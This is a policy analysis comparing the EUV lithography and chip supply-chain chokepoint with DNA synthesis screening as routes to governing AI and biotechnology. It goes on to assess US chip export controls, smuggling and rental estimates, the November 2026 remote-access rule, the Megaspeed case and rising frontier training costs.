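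ASML has 100% of the EUV market. Its machines are also easy to count. According to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, ASML makes only about 70 a year, and each costs $200 million to $300 million. Samsung recently ordered about 20 for a single factory. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export a machine. In 2019 the United States pressed the Dutch government to block a sale to China, and export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since.

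### Making advanced chips without EUV

A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with a DUV machine, adding part of the pattern each time. Low and colleagues say this technique, called multipatterning, works down to the "7 nm" generation of chips. (These labels no longer match the size of anything on the chip, but a smaller number means a more advanced process.) TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips.

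Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, relies on this method. Most of China's cutting-edge production is still at around 7 nm, although its chipmakers claim to have come close to 3 nm. According to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, SMIC packs one kind of feature more tightly than Intel does in its newest processors, but at far greater expense than with EUV.

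The expense comes from the extra exposures, which take time, and from small errors in lining them up, which ruin chips. TrendForce reported an investor estimate that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, and that as few as 33% of the chips on them might work. At those extremes, if 80% of TSMC's chips worked, each working chip from SMIC would cost about 3.6 times as much. The estimate is second-hand and unconfirmed. A gap that large would ruin an ordinary business, but a government that wanted the chips badly enough could pay it.

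*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the most advanced AI systems to EUV. This is reasonable for the frontier, where developers want huge numbers of the fastest and most efficient chips, but less convincing for any fixed level of capability. Nvidia's A100, on which many developers trained their largest models until about 2022, was a 7 nm chip that TSMC made with DUV machines. A country limited to DUV can therefore make chips of a kind once used at the frontier, and can use more of them to make up for their lower speed.

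DUV lithography, the substitute for EUV, also depends heavily on ASML. Low and colleagues put ASML's share of immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, at 98.7%. These machines pass light through a layer of very pure water to sharpen its focus. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The Dutch government has since blocked many advanced models, but Chinese factories can still buy some immersion machines. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, aims to end those purchases. If it succeeded, China would have to build its own machines to add capacity at 7 nm.

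### When China could build its own machines

Jacobs relays a Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen, China, finished a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it has not produced a working chip. The team includes several former ASML engineers and took parts from older machines bought second-hand. Huawei coordinates the wider project, which officially aims to produce working chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to it think 2030 is more realistic.

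In autumn 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, displayed an EUV light source that it says produces more than 15 watts. ASML's early demonstration equipment produced about 10 watts in 2007, but ASML measures the power left after mirrors have collected and focused the light, while Langdao Silex appears to have measured it at the plasma. Comparing the two figures therefore probably overstates the start-up's progress. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody outside the company has seen the device running. Even ASML's early NXE:3400 machines, at 125 to 150 watts, were not powerful enough for mass production.

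The forecasts look further apart than they are, because they refer to different milestones.

| Who | Domestic immersion DUV | Domestic EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's target | No date given | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | No date given | Working chips by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
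| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s | Large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s |
| The bank UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within a decade |

Patel's forecast for EUV is compatible with that of Low and colleagues, who start from ASML's history. They point out that ASML had "pre-commercial" machines for 13 years before chipmakers could use them commercially, so a Chinese machine that reached the same stage in 2030 might still be far from mass production. China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which approach works and has heavy state support, but its suppliers of lasers, mirrors and other parts do not start from the same position as ASML's did.

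UBS based its estimate mainly on patents. *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术*, in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报, reports that UBS analysts put China about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before volume production. At ASML's pace, China would reach volume production in about 2041. Patents are a rough measure, since a firm can patent a light source long before it can build a dependable machine, but independent experts broadly agree with UBS. Jo (2026) interviewed South Korean specialists for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. They suspect that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade other governments that export controls are futile, and partly because state-funded projects have to show results.

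The real disagreement is about DUV. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports the UBS forecast of high-volume production between 2028 and 2031, several years before the date that Low and colleagues give. UBS may be counting machines produced, while Low and colleagues require factories to be using them to make 7 nm chips at scale. News since the June forecast favours the earlier date. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* cites reports that China has begun making its own immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, compared with about 130 a year at ASML.

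ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October 2026 that the likelihood of major Chinese competition was "still pretty low". He has an interest in reassuring them, and ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 machine sales to come from China. He also said that Chinese companies would be much more motivated to build their own tools if they lost access to ASML's (Asianet Newsable, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*), which is harder to dismiss. Export controls therefore reduce some of the advantage they rely on.

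The EUV chokepoint will probably hold for about another decade, and perhaps into the 2040s. That is long enough for export controls, a chip register or a treaty negotiation, but it may be too short for the halt Scher and colleagues propose, which they think might last several decades.

### Chip factories, memory and Nvidia

AI chips also depend on several other companies, some harder to replace than others. TSMC makes most AI chips. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines, but TSMC's skill in making chips with few defects is difficult to copy. Opening a new factory takes years even for TSMC. It announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, although the US welcomed the plant and TSMC could draw on its own engineers.

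High-bandwidth memory supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Two of its three main makers are South Korean and one is American, so controlling it takes at least two governments. Memory makers also depend on ASML. SK Hynix has committed about 11.9 trillion won (over $8 billion) to EUV machines for its South Korean factories, while China's ChangXin Memory Technologies is under financial pressure because multipatterning raises its costs.

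Nvidia is the easiest of these companies to replace. If a government stopped its sales, TSMC could make more chips for Google, Amazon and AMD instead. But Nvidia is closer than ASML in the supply chain to any harm from AI. It knows how many AI chips it has sold and who first bought them, whereas ASML's machines print phone processors and ordinary memory as well as AI chips.

A leading AI chip needs an EUV machine, a factory that can use it, and fast memory, so a government that controls any one of these can block the chip's production. Countries can therefore share the work of enforcement, and the controls can still work if one fails. For example, a new memory supplier would still need someone who could make the processor.

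Controls on EUV machines take effect slowly because they act so early in the supply chain. Blocking a machine today prevents the chips it would have printed over the next several years, but it doesn't affect the chips companies already own or the EUV machines ASML has already delivered. It also doesn't reveal what anyone does with a chip. For that, governments need rules on the chips themselves, which buyers can try to evade by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

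### How suppliers screen DNA orders

In 2002, scientists in New York State built a working poliovirus from purchased DNA, using its published genetic sequence and no live virus. One of them said they meant it as a warning. DNA suppliers had already begun to check their orders when five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in November 2009. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the consortium's protocol works.

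A supplier compares the ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public database of known genes. Software flags any close match, and a human expert decides whether to accept the order, ask for more information about the customer or refuse it. The supplier also asks for the customer's name, institution and shipping address, and checks the name against government watch lists. Consortium members promise to supply regulated sequences only to laboratories doing legitimate research. They keep records for at least eight years so that investigators can trace orders.

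DNA synthesis screening shows a regulator what a customer wants to make, who wants it and why. A chip supplier learns only how much computing power a customer wants. Synthetic DNA is also much closer to the harm, because the customer then needs a laboratory, skill and time, but no other rare product. Refusing a DNA order therefore has an immediate effect, whereas refusing to sell an EUV machine affects AI training only years later.

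Much of the cost of screening every DNA order is experts' time, which does not get cheaper as synthesis does, so screening has taken up a growing share of suppliers' costs. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip screening "may win the order". His firm would benefit if the law imposed the same cost on its competitors, but his account of the incentive is plausible regardless.

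### How much of the supply passes through screening

The consortium has claimed that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis, but that figure dates from 2009. Since then, companies have merged, new ones have opened in many countries, and laboratories have begun to buy machines that make DNA on site. The members' share may still be about 80%, but the 2009 claim is poor evidence of it.

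Newer figures mostly count companies instead of output. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) list this as one of four goals for the field in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, which suggests that they do not think companies have reached it.

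It is also unclear how well the companies screen orders. In May 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies had filled test orders that screening was meant to catch. The consortium replied that the study was misleading because the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had carried out their checks correctly. This is a fair defence of the members' staff, who had reason to trust the buyer, but it is less reassuring about the system. The study did not test how the companies would have treated an unknown buyer, and the consortium did not offer a test that did.

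Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 DNA suppliers and found that they treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it. But the suppliers' screening methods varied in sensitivity, which Kane and Parker blamed on the lack of common oversight. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft scientists and DNA suppliers showed that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening tools. The team then helped write a software patch, and the updated tools caught all but 3% of the dangerous sequences in a second round of testing. Screening software therefore needs constant updating.

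Differences between suppliers matter more in DNA synthesis than in the chip market. If ASML refuses to sell a buyer an EUV machine, the buyer has no other seller, but a customer refused by one DNA company can try another. Preventing a pandemic is a weakest-link problem, so it depends more on the least careful supplier than on the average one.

### Benchtop machines and other routes

A benchtop synthesiser is about the size of an office printer and makes DNA inside the laboratory, so its owner can make a sequence without sending it to a supplier or showing it to anyone outside. Screening can still work if the manufacturer builds the check into the machine, so that each job needs approval before it runs. The manufacturer can also check who is buying the machine. After the sale, control depends on the machine's software and on the manufacturer keeping track of who owns it, much as it does with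 AI chips.

Synthesis is also only one way to obtain a dangerous organism. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, stresses that researchers can alter existing DNA without making any from scratch. Screening therefore matters most for pathogens that people cannot easily collect. Smallpox is the clearest case, because the virus no longer circulates and officially exists in only two laboratories. If a pathogen circulates in wild animals, people could still obtain it without synthesis.

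Perfect control of one step in chipmaking would be enough to block production of AI chips, because every step has to succeed. There are alternative routes to a dangerous organism, so perfect control of one would still leave the others.

### The American policy of November 2026

Screening in the United States was voluntary for most of its history. The government published guidance in 2010 and a broader version in 2023. A 2024 framework would have required scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that certified that they screened, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary from the US health department's ASPR. In May 2025, shortly after that requirement was due to begin, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within about three months.

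The replacement came 15 months after the deadline. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also known as NSTM-6. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, it will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will then have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The main rules are as follows:

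- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), using a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
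- Violators can lose their funding immediately and their eligibility for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, and fraud law also applies.

The largest change is that NIST will test screening tools and suppliers itself, whereas a supplier's own statement would have been enough under the earlier framework. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt, one of the scientists behind the test orders, also welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague.

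The policy's greatest weakness is that its penalties work through federal money, so it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research has the same gap. How much this gap matters depends on what suppliers do. Epstein and colleagues expected almost all suppliers to meet the standards if the National Institutes of Health alone, which distributes most federal life sciences funding, required it. NTI is less hopeful about suppliers that serve only private customers, because they would have little reason to bear the cost.

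Both predictions may be correct. A large supplier with many university customers will probably run one screening system for all its orders, because running two would be awkward. A small supplier without such customers can ignore the policy. Screening could then cover a very high share of orders by volume but miss the suppliers most useful to a malicious buyer.

Gronvall noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in laboratories. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time, and its funding is uncertain. A later president can revise the policy, as Trump did with the one before it.

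### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Only a law could cover every gene synthesis supplier. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, also supports. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. A bipartisan House bill on screening, H.R. 10197, is narrower, according to ChinaTalk. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in 2027. The sponsors would first have to reintroduce both bills, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January.

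The bills have support from the AI industry. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter that asked Congress to make screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists the Nobel laureate David Baker and the cryptographer Martin Hellman among the other signatories. The signatories wanted the same rules for every manufacturer and records that would make orders traceable, and they called the letter "a rare moment of agreement". AI executives had good reason to worry, since their models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. Compulsory screening would also place little burden on their own companies because, as ChinaTalk observes, most of that burden falls on DNA suppliers.

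An American law would not bind a Chinese company that sold only to customers outside the United States, so ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the agenda of talks between the United States and China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects trade to help, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American standards. Trade pressure would reach large exporters more easily than small local firms. Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would legally require screening regardless of who funds the research.

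### How the two chokepoints compare

The chip chokepoint is much harder to get round than DNA synthesis screening. A government can slow the growth of a rival's AI industry through ASML even though the rival knows exactly what it is losing. Screening can hinder individuals and small groups with limited skill, whom cheaper synthesis and better AI advice may help most, but it cannot stop a determined state, which could make its own DNA.

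DNA synthesis screening is better than control over EUV machines at telling dangerous uses from harmless ones. Under screening, most customers wait a little longer for their orders, and only a few have to explain themselves. Control over EUV machines cannot distinguish a hospital's AI model from a weapons designer's, so it slows both. Whether this evidence makes AI easier to govern than biology depends on the aim. Concentrated supply helps more with limiting the total amount of frontier computing than with catching a particular misuse, where it helps much less.

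| Test | EUV machines | DNA synthesis screening |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier share | ASML makes all of them | Consortium members claimed about 80% of gene synthesis in 2009; many companies sell DNA, and about a third of them are in China |
| Substitutes | DUV machines, to about 7 nm and at higher cost; ASML dominates these too | Benchtop machines, natural or stored samples, and changes to existing organisms |
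| Time to rebuild elsewhere | Probably a decade or more | Little or none, because suppliers already operate in many countries |
| Visibility of use | Machines are easy to find, but they do not show how anyone will use the chips | High where suppliers screen, because the order shows the sequence and the buyer; low for older benchtop machines |
| Closeness to harm | Far: factories must make chips, and developers must then train and run a model | Near: the buyer still needs a laboratory and skill |

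## What chip export controls show about enforcement

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to use its hold over advanced chips to keep them from China. This is the main real test so far of whether a government can use a compute chokepoint. The test is messy because the aims of the controls changed from one administration to the next and officials knowingly left some routes open.

### Four years of changing rules

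The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. On 7 October 2022 it limited exports to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). In October 2023 it tightened these limits. It also barred exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China or Macau (The National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that this round aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

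In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries and controlled the weights of some models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule had no replacement for the next eighteen months.

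US policy on weaker chips tightened and then loosened in 2025. In April, the government began to require a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with export limits. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that officials then approved only limited quantities. In December, the administration allowed sales of the H200, which the think tank rates as almost six times as powerful. Exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American buyers short of chips and send the chips for independent testing in the United States, and the government took a 25% charge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that allowing these sales while Congress was considering limits on China's remote access to chips sent "mixed signals" about what the United States wanted.

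Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The approved chips may not all have arrived, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips. Beijing made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

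### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could often rent them. As demand moved abroad, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. On 16 November 2026 BIS published a rule to close this route, which took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains four main changes:

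- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that gives a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- They also need one for any advanced chip sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
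- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to clear advanced chips for designers in restricted countries.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally dead.

The rule sets "significant" at 12 million total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s, which is also the figure in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

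A cluster of that size would need about five months at full speed to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and more than four years to perform 10^26. The limit is therefore far below what a frontier developer uses, and low enough to cover large inference services as well as training. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting chips among data centres linked to work as one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), someone who bought chips for local customers also needs a licence before renting Chinese customers more than the limit, even if they had no part in the original export.

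The rule has several gaps. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products a user sees. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses a lot of computing power for this, and BIS would have to check that it used rented chips for nothing else. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

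The legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now says its 2023 rule already banned such rentals, which surprised many of the companies involved. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

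### How many chips got through

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China, and the estimates come from different kinds of evidence. Researchers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Using several sources, they estimated that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled in 2024, a figure repeated in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

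Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The lower end is firmer than the wide range suggests, because the cases documented in indictments and investigative reporting already add up to nearly 300,000 (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). The upper end depends on how much smuggling went undetected.

Customs records support the view that the total is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found a much wider gap for Taiwan, where China recorded 75 times the server value that Taiwan reported sending. Part of this gap is innocent, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. The category also includes ordinary servers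 that anyone may export, but Nanos and colleagues infer from the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 that many were AI servers. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, and say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If those chips use as much power as chips in an H100 server, that would be about 1.2 million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range.

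Estimates of all the compute that China can use, including rented chips, are just as rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compared a count of the chips supplied with an estimate based on what Chinese models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, which would be at most 14% of the world total. ChinaTalk was confident in this figure only to within a factor of ten. Sastry and colleagues' case for compute governance relies on chips being easy to count, but after four years of controls, outsiders still cannot say precisely how many chips China, the main target, has.

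Rented chips make up a growing part of the Chinese total:

| Estimate | China's compute (H100-equivalents) | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million (22%) |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for 2027 | 8.8 million | 2.8 million (32%) |

These figures appear in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report from October 2026. They match the think tank's summary, cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, that renting would provide about a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. ChinaTalk's November estimate is slightly lower, at about a fifth. But rented chips tend to sit in large clusters, so ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China could use for frontier training.

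Rented compute is also easier to find than smuggled chips. About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. Large data centres need power lines and landlords, whereas a smuggler can send a few servers at a time through a chain of shell companies.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, shows how control can fail after a sale. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling some of its Nvidia chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

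Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), which draws on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. But Nvidia sells many of its chips to computer makers, which resell them in servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place and that no single company could stop it, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German investors' report. Huang had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but his description of the supply chain fits the customs records.

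On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to use software that verifies the chips' location. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. This is a modest version of the location-reporting chips that Barnett wants.

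Officials' decisions were the other weakness. American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, as Freedom Bunker also reports. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce did not put the company on its Entity List, the main trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four other parts of the government had supported the listing "for months", but that Commerce "has the pen". Because the inspection had already alerted Megaspeed, avoiding a tip-off is a weak reason for the delay, though investigators sometimes postpone public steps for that purpose.

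The effect of the listing was also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, noted that Commerce had left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made products. He doubted that the listing would much affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. However, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate worldwide rule already covers those chips, and that the listing means officials will refuse licences by default.

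Chinese companies may also have influenced the rules on legal sales. According to a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Commerce showed Nvidia its draft conditions for H200 sales, and Nvidia passed on edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits.

Licensing did stop some very large orders. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The controls have therefore worked best on well-known companies that apply in their own names, and worst on intermediaries and in cases where one department could hold up a decision that others wanted. Concentrated control makes such delays more likely, because enforcement depends on a single office.

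### Did the controls slow China?

Those who think the controls worked point to Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei could make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Huawei is held back partly because its chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines.

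Chinese developers also behave as if they lack chips. According to Expansión, only two of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 were built with Chinese chips. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies are not allowed to buy. If this unconfirmed claim is right, these companies rented or smuggled the chips because domestic ones were inadequate.

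The opposing case starts from the quality of Chinese models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best of them about six and a half months behind the best American ones, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute. That ratio is an Institute for Progress estimate and seems to refer to training compute. Epoch AI's estimate of where all AI chips have gone implies a ratio of about seven.

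Critics also argue that controls gave China a reason to build its own chips. Huawei has brought forward its next training chip by three quarters, to early 2027, and DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei hardware that year. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Beijing was "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency". In his written testimony, he also linked China's focus on efficient models to limited compute.

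The six-month gap between models does not show which of these readings is right, because compute is only one of its causes. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. Chip export controls do not prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and the institute thinks Chinese developers use it to recover about half of that lead.

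The source of the chips behind Chinese models is better evidence, and it favours the view that controls slowed Chinese developers. If domestic supply had replaced American chips, developers would have little reason to pay smugglers. It is harder to test whether controls hastened domestic supply, since Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency before 2022. Controls plausibly added urgency, but they also held back domestic supply. Epoch AI names a shortage of high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main obstacle, and the United States restricted that memory in 2024.

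The failures also came partly from not applying the controls. Renting was largely open until November 2026 and H200 sales were legal for most of that year, so the record is weak evidence of what a strict and steady policy would have done. The new rule is a better test. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites reports that Z.ai's next model was late and might slip into 2027 or later because of the rule. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and American companies were cracking down on distillation at the same time.

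Even good enforcement seems to delay China by months rather than decades. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule blocks delays the country's frontier compute by just over a month by the end of 2028. The rule would have to block roughly half of that rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

The Institute for Progress also estimated that the United States would have gained 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it had banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody had smuggled any. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth a little over three months, so a 31-fold advantage would give a lead of about 16 months. The two ratios measure slightly different things, but the extra lead is small either way. A halt as long as the one Scher and colleagues have in mind would need a far longer lead.

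### Slowing a rival and restraining everyone

American export controls do not limit American developers. BIS says its newest rule is meant to protect national security, and the rule would achieve that even if every American company trained larger models than before.

80,000 Hours still connects the controls to safety. Some people argue that the United States cannot risk slowing down because China would overtake it. If Chinese progress depends on American chips, the United States could withhold them and gain time to be careful. This fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader who knows every team's capability takes as many precautions as its lead allows. A real company, however, may use its lead to widen the gap instead. Controls may also increase hostility between the two countries, which raises the risk in the model.

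Smuggling does more damage to a ban on training dangerous models than to the US effort to stay well ahead of China. To stay ahead, the United States needs only to keep the ratio of compute in its favour, so a few hundred thousand smuggled chips reduce the benefit without cancelling it. A ban could fail if even one group got enough chips. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, smugglers have already brought enough chips into China for dozens of clusters that could each pass the EU's training-compute threshold in weeks. MIRI's draft, which allows nobody more than 16 unmonitored chips, would need much better enforcement than the United States has achieved.

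A shared agreement would have a large advantage over export controls because the importing government would help enforce it. Chinese authorities often ignore the grey market in chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and American inspectors cannot search a data centre in Shenzhen. Under an agreement, Beijing would have its own reason to look for violations, if only to find them before the United States did. Cooperation from other governments already matters. American agents inspected Megaspeed alongside Singaporean police, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

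Export controls have made such an agreement harder to start. Smuggled chips have left few records for inspectors to check, and American and Dutch officials have less influence over the supply chain for Huawei's chips. Chinese officials would also have reason to suspect that a chip register proposed by the United States, which has spent four years withholding chips from China, was another way to keep China behind.

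## Rising AI training costs and falling biotechnology costs

Some people expect AI to become easier to govern over time and biotechnology to become harder, because their costs are moving in opposite directions. Training a leading AI model gets more expensive every year, so fewer organisations can afford it, while reading and writing DNA gets cheaper, so more people can afford to do it.

The AI and DNA figures in this argument measure different things. The AI figure is the cost of training the best model at the time, and the best model becomes more capable each year. The DNA figures are the cost of a fixed task, such as reading one human genome. Fixed tasks have become cheaper in AI too, and work at the frontier has become more expensive in parts of biology. Between 1950 and 2010, for example, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about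 every nine years.

### What the best model costs

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models whose training runs were among the ten largest when the models came out. The cost of such a run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9).

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train. Because a developer can reuse its chips after a training run, they counted only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. The $40 million also excludes research costs. When they added earlier experiments and staff pay for GPT-4 and three other models, staff pay made up between 29% and 49% of the total.

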